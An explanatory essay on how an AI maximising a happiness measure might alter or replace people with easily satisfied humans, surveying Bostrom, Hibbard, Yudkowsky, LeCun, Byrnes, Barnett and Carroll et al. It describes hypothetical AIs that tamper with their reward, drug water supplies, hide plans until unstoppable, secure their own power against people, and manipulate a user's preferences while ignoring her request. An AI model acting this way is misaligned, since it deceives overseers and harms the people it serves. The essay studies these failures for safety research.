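# Replacing humanity with easily satisfied humans: how a badly chosen AI objective could lead there, and why it is counted as a catastrophe

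## The scenario and the ideas it rests on

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have long asked what would happen if a very capable AI had a simple, kindly goal, such as making people happy. The worry is that the AI could reach this goal without improving anyone's life. It could change people until almost anything satisfied them, or it could bring about a population of new people who are content with very little and let the old population disappear. Everyone alive at the end would be satisfied, yet several of these writers consider the outcome a catastrophe comparable to human extinction.

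Most of them offer the story as an illustration, not a detailed forecast. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, said outright that it was not their job to predict a good or a bad outcome. The happiness examples stand for a wider class of failures, in which an AI satisfies its stated goal in a way that defeats the intention behind it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this *perverse instantiation*. The idea is older than AI. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compares it to the stories of wish-granting genies and King Midas, and notes that the story *With Folded Hands* had apparently applied it to machines by 1947. A reader can therefore doubt every detail of what follows and still think that this class of failure is real.

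### One version of the story

Suppose that a government hands public well-being over to a very capable AI. Every citizen rates his or her life once a month on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI's goal is to make the average rating as high as possible. (The figures here are fictional.)

The average starts at 0.60. The AI finds cures for diseases, matches people to work they like and shortens their commutes, and after some years the average reaches 0.80. Then progress slows because the remaining problems are hard. People grieve, they compete for the same job or the same spouse, and their expectations rise as their circumstances improve. Raising the average from 0.80 to 0.85 by ordinary means would take more work than everything the AI has done so far.

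By now, though, the AI knows a great deal about brains. It works out that a mild drug would stop people from comparing themselves with others and expecting more. Putting the drug in the water supply costs very little and brings the average rating to 0.97 within a month. Later the AI finds that children designed from conception to be placid grow up to give ratings of 0.99 and need only a small room and plain food. It arranges for only such children to be born. A century later, people's ratings are all sincere and average 0.99.

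Bostrom tells a similar but shorter story in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book. He imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the AI can do this only as intended, by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and making money. Once it is intelligent enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and more reliably. Its goal hasn't changed, but it can now think of and do more things, so the sponsor can infer little from years of good behaviour about what it will do next. An AI that could still be stopped might also hide its plan until nobody could resist.

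Both stories assume an AI that nobody can overrule. Muehlhauser and Helm report that many researchers have argued this could come about through an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself until humans can no longer keep it from achieving its goals. A weaker AI with the same objective might still favour the drug, but people could refuse it.

### Objectives and maximising

In this literature, an objective, or *utility function*, is a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. An AI maximises it by choosing the available action with the highest expected number. An action's expected number is the sum, over every outcome it might lead to, of the outcome's number multiplied by its probability given that action. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses the standard toy case of an AI whose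 utility rises with the number of paperclips in the universe and depends on nothing else. Anything the utility function leaves out has a weight of zero, so the AI will give up any amount of it for one more paperclip.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writes down an objective that rests on human satisfaction. The AI first learns a model of the world, which includes a model of each person. To judge a possible future, it asks the modelled people in that future to rate their recent experience between 0 and 1, and it takes the average. With *r* for a rating and *n* for the number of people, the objective is, in simplified form:

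U = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Each rating depends on how the person's life is going and on the standards the person judges it by. An AI can raise U by improving lives, by changing those standards, or by changing who is included in the sum. Hibbard intends the AI only to improve lives, but he himself points out that humans are part of the environment it acts on, so it may be able to maximize U by altering them. His example is an AI that is rewarded for helping a man and then operates on the man's brain so that it gets the reward whether or not it helps him.

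Hibbard's sum covers only the people alive when the AI starts to act, so new people would add nothing to it. The monthly survey in the story above polls whoever is alive that month, so the AI can improve the result by designing new people who are easily satisfied.

### How a stand-in parts from the thing it stands for

Nobody knows how to write well-being into a formula. Hibbard, drawing on a survey of psychology by Muehlhauser and Helm, reports that people cannot even write down their own values accurately. In one experiment, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many of the men readily explained why they had preferred it. Designers who want an AI to promote well-being must therefore pick some quantity, the *measure*, to stand in for it, such as smiles, pleasure or survey answers.

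In everyday life such measures work fairly well, because the usual ways to raise people's satisfaction are to give them health, company, money or free time, which are mostly good for them. In *Complexity of value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that an AI that cared only about happiness, and could exert only a small push, might choose to give people more freedom, since a little more freedom can make a person a little happier. But a powerful AI with the same goal would not necessarily promote freedom. He argues that, of all the things it could do, the one that maximises happiness is to create a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, which involves no freedom.

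Let A be the set of options that the designers have in mind, and B the larger set that an advanced AI can consider. *Unforeseen maximum*, a reference entry on AI alignment, draws the same contrast. The highest-scoring option in A may well be good for people, because the designers chose the measure with options like those in mind. B contains everything in A, so its highest-scoring option scores at least as high, but that option may not be good for people. If even one option in B leaves people worse off and scores higher than every option that really improves their lives, a maximiser cannot be relied on to help them. If that harmful option scores highest of all, the maximiser takes it. Such options are easy to name when the measure is pleasure or survey answers.

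The outcome depends on how hard the AI optimizes as well as how widely it searches. An AI that stopped at the first good-enough option might never get as far as putting the drug in the water. The companion entry *Edge instantiation* covers systems that rank possible solutions and choose from the very top of the ranking, where odd and extreme solutions tend to be. It claims that the problem is real and that most simple patches only bring it back in another form, but that it may still have a solution.

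The first of the argument's two weak points is its assumption that the measure is too crude. A measure that ranked every option in B correctly would be safe to maximise. Yudkowsky argues against finding a simple one on the grounds that people value many things for their own sake. He cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and self-expression, and he argues that these do not reduce to one another. He concedes that nobody can be certain of this without first settling what makes something valuable.

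The other weak point is the assumption that the AI maximises anything. The essay *varieties of doom*, about the different outcomes people fear from AI, describes the novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, in which a superintelligence ordered to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies" creates new people to be perfect friends for the existing ones. The novella's author, Iceman, later retracted it as a guess about the future. He argued that language models learn human values from text and do not have utility functions of the kind the theory predicted. The essay calls the retraction premature.

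### Four things a measure might read

Proposals differ in what they would have the AI look at.

- **Outward expression.** An AI that scores smiles or cheerful voices could act on the muscles of the face, and if its designers ruled that out, IEET's discussion of Bostrom's book explains, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them (Hibbard proposed a measure of this kind in 2001, and Yudkowsky attacked it).
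- **Felt pleasure.** An AI that scores pleasure could produce it with drugs or electrodes, whatever else was happening in the person's life.
- **Reported satisfaction.** An AI that scores people's own ratings could lower the standards behind the ratings, or simply threaten the raters.
- **Fulfilled desire.** An AI that scores the share of desires that come true could remove the expensive desires and leave, or implant, ones that the world already meets.

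Each of these relates differently to the main philosophical accounts of well-being. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines well-being as what is good for a being in itself and not merely as a means to something else. *Hedonism* identifies that good with pleasure and the absence of pain, and *desire theories* with getting what one wants. *Objective list theories* hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

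On any of these accounts, a smile is only a sign of well-being, so an AI that paralyses faces into smiles has clearly failed to produce well-being itself. If hedonism is true, however, pleasure is what well-being consists of, and the sponsor with electrodes in his brain is doing as well as anyone can. The simplest desire theory implies the same about people whose few wants all come true, although its defenders can restrict which desires count. Reported satisfaction is a person's judgement about their own life, which can rise while their pleasure stays the same, and which can be wrong. Objective list theories give the most direct reason to object, since the placid children of the story lack friendship, achievement and most of the other items on Frankena's list.

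A critic who says "the AI optimised the wrong thing" may mean either that the measure failed to detect well-being, or that it detected one part of well-being perfectly and missed the rest.

### Alteration, replacement and the outcomes near them

*Alteration* raises the measure by changing existing people, while *replacement* does so by removing them, or letting them die out, and creating others who score higher. In the story, the drug is alteration and the designed births are replacement. Both produce a population of *easily satisfied humans*, meaning people, or beings that the measure counts as people, who need little to score high because they want or notice less. Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI alignment, has described such a result as humans engineered for docility and bliss.

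The two routes are open to different objections. Alteration happens to an existing person, who could in principle have agreed to it or refused. Replacement can happen without interfering with anyone alive. Everyone might live a long, contented life and merely have no successors like themselves. The distinction is less clear when a change is so thorough that the resulting person is arguably someone new.

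Even an AI whose goal refers to humans may have reason to replace the people now alive. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that happens to value humans for their symmetry. Such an AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical human, or to engineer improved ones and store them using few resources, than to keep the present population healthy and free. The same reasoning applies to an AI that values human satisfaction, except that the storage must not make the humans unhappy, so the AI has a reason to design humans who do not mind it.

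*Wireheading* means producing a reward signal or a pleasure directly, without the events it was meant to track. The word comes from science fiction, which drew on experiments of the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for the current. In writing about AI, it usually means that a system gets hold of its own reward. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) argues that an AI that can rewrite its utility function will turn it into a constant, so that every state of the world scores the same, and will then make no further progress on its task and become inert. For the people around it, this outcome is nearly the opposite of the scenario in the story. Hibbard also applies the word to an AI that alters humans to get more reward from them, so it helps to check whose reward a writer means.

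*Hedonium* is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. It need not involve people, or anything ordinarily considered a life. An AI whose objective counted pleasure regardless of who felt it would tend towards hedonium, because a human body uses many resources for the pleasure it produces. If the objective counted only human pleasure, the same pressure for efficiency would lead to easily satisfied humans instead.

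Yudkowsky shows how one outcome gives way to another in an imagined exchange between an AI and its teacher about "worthwhile happiness". The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a human in a simulated world. The teacher then has to explain why friends ought to be real. Each correction rules out one easy solution, but the next easiest is still available.

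Some people may find the extreme end of that progression attractive. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, contends that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. These utilitarians would be choosing such a future deliberately, whereas the designers in the story did not want the future they produced.

The best-known danger from AI comes from systems with no interest in human happiness. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe AIs that bear people no malice but have other uses for the energy and materials people need to survive. According to *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the same online supplement, even an AI with limited wants would probably kill people incidentally, because they live where it would build. An indifferent AI would leave no humans,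 whereas the AI in the story may leave billions and attends closely to their state of mind.

### Why the word "catastrophe"

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, this includes futures where humans survive but have permanently lost most of what their future could have been worth. *Malignant AI failure mode*, an encyclopedia-style entry on Bostrom's categories, lists perverse instantiation among the failures that end in existential catastrophe.

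If the placid children of the story count as human, humanity has not died out, so the case for calling the result a catastrophe must rest on its permanence and on the loss of something valuable. Permanence is easier to argue for, because an AI with this objective has a reason to prevent any change that would make people harder to please, and people who are content with everything have no reason to ask for such a change. The loss of value is more disputed, because a hedonist who considers only the pleasure may see no loss.

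Some philosophers count replacement as a danger even when the successors are well off. *Group prioritarianism*, a paper on why AI should not replace humanity, treats being replaced by beings it calls "supers" as a possible existential risk to humanity, while staying neutral on whether well-being consists in pleasure, satisfied preferences or a list of goods. *varieties of doom* objects to using one word for all such outcomes. It values a universe settled by a humanlike successor species at perhaps 70% of one settled by humans, even if the successors had killed us, and far above a universe of "meaningless squiggles". The easily satisfied humans in this scenario are physically more like us than any such species, but they may share less of what we care about.

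## Crude measures of happiness, and whether a capable AI would see through them

Many people who hear about the drugged water supply or the electrodes object that an AI clever enough to carry out such a plan would be clever enough to know that nobody wanted it. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years over a version of this objection, starting from a paragraph Hibbard published in 2001. An AI "knowing better" can mean several things, and the two men did not always mean the same one.

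### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to give intelligent machines emotions instead of laws to obey, and above all an unconditional love for humans. Engineers would begin with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into a more complex machine as its basic values, so that human happiness rewarded it and human unhappiness punished it. The complex machine would also learn to predict future human happiness and treat those predictions as values too.

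One attraction of the plan is that nobody has to define happiness, because the recogniser learns it from examples. Another is that hurting people doesn't help the machine meet its objective, as long as it makes them look unhappy.

In 2006 Yudkowsky quoted the paragraph in a draft book chapter on AI risk and asked whether a superintelligence with these values would end up covering the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. A smiling person needs food, shelter and some reason to smile, whereas a molecular smiley needs only a few atoms. If the recogniser counts both as smiles, an AI that can rearrange matter at that scale gets far more reward from making the pictures.

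Hibbard (2006) replied on several public mailing lists. Yudkowsky had followed the quotation with a story about a failed US Army neural network, and Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any living human, and that it would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. He added that he had improved the idea in 2004 so that the machine never stops learning what happiness is. In this version, one set of learning processes recognises humans and their happiness, and is reinforced when the humans it currently recognises agree with its judgements. Another set learns how to behave, and its reward is the happiness that the first set recognises.

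Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day, in a message headed *Re: Two draft papers*. He said the army story illustrated a general difficulty with supervised learning, in which a program adjusts itself until it reproduces the labels people have attached to examples, and that Hibbard had not shown an algorithm that avoids this difficulty. He added that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody has occasion to label one "not a smile". Once it can make them, the programmers' horrified frowns count for very little against an enormous number of smileys. On whether the AI would notice the mistake, he replied that nobody hands the AI its code to look over and return if it is faulty: "The AI *is* the code." He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version.

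Hibbard and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different components. Hibbard's sentence was about the recogniser, which he expected to be very accurate. Yudkowsky took it to mean that the superintelligence as a whole would realise what its makers had meant. An AI could understand very well what people think of molecular smileys and still have a poor recogniser setting its reward. That understanding would protect people only if the design connected it to the reward.

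### What training examples leave open

Two years later, Yudkowsky took up Hibbard's claim about accuracy in *Magical Categories* (2008). He began with the army story, which he admits may not be true. Researchers collect 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a neural network on half of each set, and it sorts the rest perfectly. The Pentagon then tries it on its own photographs and finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

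Yudkowsky supports the story with a calculation. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. He defines a concept as a rule that sorts every possible image into "yes" or "no", so there are 2 raised to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible concepts. Each labelled example halves the number of concepts that still fit, so a learner with no preference among concepts would need a label for every possible image before it could settle on one. Real learners need far fewer labels because they have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. Their conclusions about a new case depend on that bias as well as on the examples.

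Suppose an AI has learned from photographs that its trainers labeled "yes" for smiles and "no" for frowns, cats, boats and cars. Years later it encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. Some concepts that fit all the old labels exclude the molecular smileys, and others include them. Yudkowsky says Hibbard finds the right answer obvious because he knows what he wants the AI to do. For a different purpose, such as sorting paintings, someone would call the *Mona Lisa* a smile, though she is only paint. Technology also creates cases that the old examples cannot settle even in principle. An AI could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether it was murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with catastrophic brain damage.

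The count proves less than it may seem to, because it applies to all learning from examples, including a child's learning of the word "smile", and children usually get there. Whether an AI generalises as people would like depends on its particular bias, and finding out requires looking at actual systems. One of Yudkowsky's own comparisons illustrates this. He mocked the idea of producing a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves, but neural networks that learn from the results of games, combined with a search through possible moves, have since become far stronger than any human. Chess is still an easy case, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules settle who has won, while nothing comparable settles whether a person is happy.

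Yudkowsky has another argument, which applies even if the recogniser picks out exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. The AI would seem to work well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Later, Yudkowsky writes, it would tear off a face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies. He makes the same argument about the 2004 revision. If human agreement defines happiness, the AI can mass-produce things that resemble its programmers and say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

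This second argument matters more for the prospect of easily satisfied humans. Molecular smileys score well only if the recogniser mistakes a picture for a person, so a better recogniser rules them out. But a person whose standards an AI has lowered is still a person and is content, so an accurate recogniser of human happiness would correctly give them a high score. Better recognition therefore pushes the AI away from smileys and towards real humans who are easy to please, and further gains in accuracy would not change that outcome.

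By 2014 Hibbard himself was warning that an AI might alter humans. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he calls this "corrupting the reward generator" and equates it with Bostrom's perverse instantiation. He still wanted AI to learn from people, but in his later equations, people as they are at one time judge outcomes at a different time, so the AI gains nothing by changing the judges.

Hibbard had also become less confident about safeguards in general. His book contrasts a self-driving car, whose passengers can understand its simple model of the street, with a company's imagined AI that talks to everyone and models how billions of people influence one another. The company's chief executive cannot understand that model, so he just tells the AI to maximise profits. A human manager given the same instruction would balance it against norms such as not killing and not stealing. Hibbard says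 the AI will respect those norms only if its instructions include them.

### From smiles to the whole of human value

In Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation, an AI told to make us smile paralyses our faces into smiles, and an AI told to make us happy implants electrodes in our brains. The second outcome is bad because the goal left out everything else the designers cared about.

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), tries to show how much people leave unmentioned when they make a wish. He imagines an unintelligent device, the Outcome Pump, that keeps resetting time until the outcome its user specified happens to occur. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, points the device at her photograph and tells it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.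 If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

He wanted her to live, but he also cared whether she was burned, whether the rescue traumatised her, whether she could see her friends and family afterwards, and, to a lesser degree, whether the family dog survived. Yudkowsky thinks people don't notice how much they take for granted in such a request because they never think of the plans they would find horrible. He concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

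The thesis behind the story, *complexity of value*, can be stated in terms of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Yudkowsky holds that the complexity of all the judgements a person would make is finite but large. On this view, a page of computer code could not encode Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. Yudkowsky adds that many items on the list have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones. A companion manufactured to adore its owner, for instance, might satisfy most short definitions of a friend.

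Part of what the thesis implies is true by definition. If the shortest program that reproduces a person's judgements is long, any shorter program must disagree with those judgements somewhere, so a designer who writes a short measure of well-being must have left something out.

The thesis doesn't settle how bad the omission is. The short program's answers might differ from the person's only in trivial cases, or in cases that never arise. A disaster also requires an AI that searches hard for high scores. And a machine may still be able to learn a long program, since large neural networks contain billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The thesis is a strong argument against hand-written measures, but it must be combined with the arguments about generalisation to count against measures that an AI learns from people.

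### LeCun's built-in drives

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a proposal much like Hibbard's in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that sketches a design for an AI loosely modelled on the brain. One part, the intrinsic cost module, computes a single number for the machine's "discomfort" from the present state of the world or from a future the machine predicts. The machine acts to keep this number low over the long run. A separate part, the critic, learns from experience to estimate what the number will be later.

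LeCun lists drives that designers might build into the module. Some concern the machine itself, such as pain, hunger (a low battery) and curiosity. Others would make the machine feel good when it is among humans, when they praise it or when it perceives joy in them, and bad when they are in pain. He wants the module to be unchangeable so that the machine's behaviour cannot drift.

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that LeCun describes these social drives in a few phrases and never says what code would produce them. Byrnes therefore fills in a version himself. Human raters watch footage from a robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby feel joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether somebody is praising it,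 and whether somebody is in pain. A neural network then learns to predict a weighted total:

S = w₁ × interaction + w₂ × joy + w₃ × company + w₄ × praise − w₅ × pain

Every weight is positive. The engineers freeze the network and install it in the cost module, where a high S means low discomfort.

Suppose the AI straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, and in their delirium they repeatedly thank it for keeping the drip on. This scene gets the highest marks for interaction, joy, company and praise and the lowest for pain, so it has the highest possible S whatever the weights. This can happen even if the network answers all five questions correctly, because none of them covers how dreadful the scene is in human terms.

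Byrnes sees two places where misreading can also come back in. The frozen network has to judge scenes unlike any the raters saw, and the critic has to judge plans unlike anything the AI has tried. The AI's own search makes both problems worse. It might notice that films of happy people raise its score, start making its own, and discover that certain odd textures raise the score far more than any real scene does. Researchers call such inputs *adversarial examples*, and no one knows how to make neural networks reliably immune to them. Likewise, an AI that compares many strange inventions will tend to pick the one whose drawbacks its critic most underestimates. If LeCun's module really is unchangeable, as he wants it to be to protect against drift, any errors in the score will be preserved too.

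The remaining drives do not make the machine easier to correct. A machine that dislikes hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it, and a curious one has a reason to avoid depending on people for new things to do. Deleting these drives would not reassure LeCun's critics, since Byrnes thinks that the machine may need curiosity to work and that almost any ambitious goal creates similar reasons.

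Byrnes shows that a few phrases about joy and praise are not enough to describe a kind machine, but he acknowledges the limits of his criticism. The scoring scheme he criticizes is his guess at what LeCun had in mind, and he invites LeCun to correct it. He also grants that an AI of this kind would not automatically try to buy heroin, for much the same reason that he doesn't. A creature can know that something would feel wonderful and still avoid it because of the goals it has already learned. Even so, he guesses that some failure of this general type would be fairly likely. He thinks the problem can probably be solved, since most human brains contain some mechanism for kindness, and *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to his essay, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might meet his objections.

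### Misunderstanding people, and not being moved by them

The dispute mixes two claims. One is that an AI would misunderstand what people meant by happiness. The other is that it would understand them perfectly well but pursue something else, because its goal did not depend on what they meant. Evidence that AI systems understand people bears heavily on the first claim but much less on the second.

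Richard Loosemore, a long-standing critic of scenarios in which an AI pursues a crude measure of happiness, calls the entire class logically incoherent in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He predicts that an AI on such a course would detect the fault in itself. A longer essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argues that we would think a person insane for proposing to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains to enjoy sitting in bottles of dopamine, and that the same proposal from a machine should not count as superintelligence.

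Loosemore suspects his opponents of what he calls a Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that the AI is so certain of its conclusions that no protest can shake them. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* answers that nobody he criticises believes this. In Yudkowsky's view, the AI understands the protests and updates its beliefs about what people want, but carries on because its goal was never to give people what they want.

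Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, gives the philosophical basis for this reply. In 1739 David Hume noticed that writers slide from statements about what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. In modern terms, an agent's beliefs about the world do not determine how it ranks outcomes. For any mind that prefers a rich and varied civilisation to a universe of paperclips, one can describe another with the same beliefs and the opposite preference. More knowledge therefore doesn't repair a bad goal. Bostrom answers the objection similarly, saying that the AI may well realise that electrodes are not what its programmers meant, but that its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what they meant.

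This reply to Loosemore works, provided the AI has a fixed goal that makes no reference to anyone's intentions. His complaint would have much more force if the AI's goal were to do what its makers meant, because learning that they would be appalled by the dopamine would then be a decisive reason to stop. Hume's point shows only that both kinds of AI are possible. Which kind people build depends on how they build it and on what the AI already understands while its goals are still forming.

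Yudkowsky's own writing can sound like a worry that the AI will misunderstand. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a category such as "good", which no set of training examples can fully mark out. The natural way to reconcile this with the later statements is that the AI has to acquire the right concept as its goal while it is still immature. If it comes to understand the concept only when it is powerful, it has no reason to adopt it as a goal.

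### What language models have changed

Language models provide a fairly direct test of the misunderstanding claim. A current model asked to help get someone's mother out of a burning building does not suggest blowing up the building. It would almost certainly say that a galaxy of molecular smiley faces contains no happiness, and it can explain why people might object to a tranquilliser in the water supply. Networks that learn from large amounts of human material classify many unfamiliar cases roughly as people would, which supports Hibbard on the point that he and Yudkowsky first argued about.

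The best-known attempt to draw out the consequences is Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which is directed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Yudkowsky. Barnett focuses on what MIRI's researchers called the value identification problem, which is to find a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones and that people could put into a machine. He insists that he is not accusing them of having thought that AI would fail to understand human values. An AI's private understanding does not solve the problem, since the AI might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, answers moral questions openly when asked, and Barnett judged its answers to be nearly as good as an average person's. He expected that people would soon be able to use such a model as an adequate "human value function".

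Barnett cites evidence that MIRI once considered this difficult. In 2016 its researcher Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called it a fairly realistic portrayal of AI. GPT-4 generally does what its user intends, so Barnett concludes that one part of the problem has turned out easier than MIRI had said and that MIRI's researchers should be somewhat more hopeful. He thinks complexity of value shows only that an AI must learn human values instead of having programmers write them out.

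MIRI's researchers reply that the hard part was always making an AI care about human values. Soares has said that aiming a powerful AI at any goal at all is much harder than choosing the goal. He remembers people in older discussions assuming that an AI could work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and watching some of them. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the story of the Outcome Pump, denying that he had ever thought a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. He says the story is about how much information a goal has to contain. MIRI's 2017 research agenda compared AI with humans, who still use contraception even though they know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

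Barnett has the stronger case on the history. The passages he quotes show that MIRI's researchers expected difficulty both in specifying the right goal and in getting an AI to pursue it. They also did not expect AI to acquire language skills so soon. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee AI reaching the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky approvingly quoted a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

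If an AI understands honesty or kindness long before it is dangerous, designers can refer to those concepts while they are still shaping what it wants. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this makes such concepts more likely to structure the AI's motivations, though it concedes that an AI can know a concept without being motivated by it. Natural selection could not aim human motives directly at genetic fitness in this way, so the contraception example is a weaker guide to AI training than it looks.

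Looking back a year later, Barnett put more weight on how the models behave. He says they usually carry out instructions as the user intended, and that the rigidly literal maximiser of older thought experiments describes them poorly. This is some evidence about the models' motivation as well as their knowledge, but it is limited. A model that cannot overpower anybody is in the position of Hibbard's young AI, for which pleasing people is the easiest way to get a reward, so both sides would predict good behaviour at that stage.

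Whether Barnett's value function would prevent a population of easily satisfied humans depends on how an AI uses it. As an adviser to an AI that takes modest steps and checks them with people, a language model would probably be enough to keep the drug out of the water. But if a more powerful AI uses the model's rating as its measure and searches every possible future for the highest-rated one, the search will find the model's mistakes along with its insights, just as Byrnes's robot finds the textures that fool its frozen network. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand moral judgement better than a human's, and he notes that Yudkowsky himself has set a much lower bar for success, that the AI should not kill everyone. An outcome with billions of contented people meets that standard. Thoughtful humans disagree about such an outcome, since a convinced hedonist would see little wrong with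 the placid children and their small rooms, and a model that had learned human judgement perfectly would have learned that disagreement too.

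## Changing people so that they are easier to satisfy

An AI whose score depends on how people will later judge their lives can raise that score by changing the people, which may be easier than fixing what they complain about.

### How the judge gets into the score

Hibbard's AI averages everyone's ratings of a possible future. His equation 7.7 defines one such rating, for a person *d* in a possible future z′:

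u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

On the left, h_d(z′) is what the person has recently experienced in that future, and u_d(z′) represents the values they use to judge it. On the right, the AI simulates asking the person for that rating. Each z″ is one way the person might come to answer, w(z″) is the number they give, and P(z″ | z′) is the probability of that exchange. The rating is an average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the modelled person says 0.6 with probability 0.5, says 0.9 with probability 0.25, and otherwise doesn't answer in time. The rating is then (0.30 + 0.225) / 0.75 = 0.7.

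z′ appears twice on the left because the same future determines both what a person experiences and how that person judges it. The AI therefore gets the same credit for changing u_d(z′) as for improving h_d(z′). The brain surgery in Hibbard's illustration is an extreme change to u_d(z′). A milder operation would reduce the patient's complaints without eliminating them. Hibbard also has parents give the ratings for young children, so an AI that changed one adult could raise several ratings at once.

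*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* credits earlier versions of this worry to Hutter and Dewey. Hutter discussed an AI that manipulates or threatens the people who reward it in 2005. Dewey described AIs in 2011 that alter their surroundings to get reward whether or not people's goals are met.

### A model in which preferences can change

An AI could make people easier to satisfy without surgery or drugs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it ignores her original request. Alice ends up eating badly, without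 guilt, and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the request might be horrified.

They credit the general point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of their co-authors, who argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that an AI that simply optimises for people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. They add a way to write this down.

Researchers commonly describe an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state and the AI takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. One fixed reward function scores every such move. In the *dynamic-reward* version, the person's way of scoring can change as well. It has five parts:

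- S, the possible states of the outside world;
- Θ, the person's possible *cognitive states*, where a cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- A, the actions open to the AI;
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability that action aₜ, taken when the world is in state sₜ and the person in state θₜ, leads to a particular new pair of states;
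- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), one reward function for each θ, which scores a move as a person in that cognitive state would score it.

T covers both the world and the mind, so one action can change either or both. Two versions of the same person can score the same event differently, because each θ has its own reward function. The designer still has to choose which version's scores the AI should maximise.

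A natural choice is to let people judge each moment as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward* objective:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

H is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the AI adds up reward. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. The monthly survey in the opening story has this form, because each month's ratings come from people as they are that month. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time also has roughly this form.

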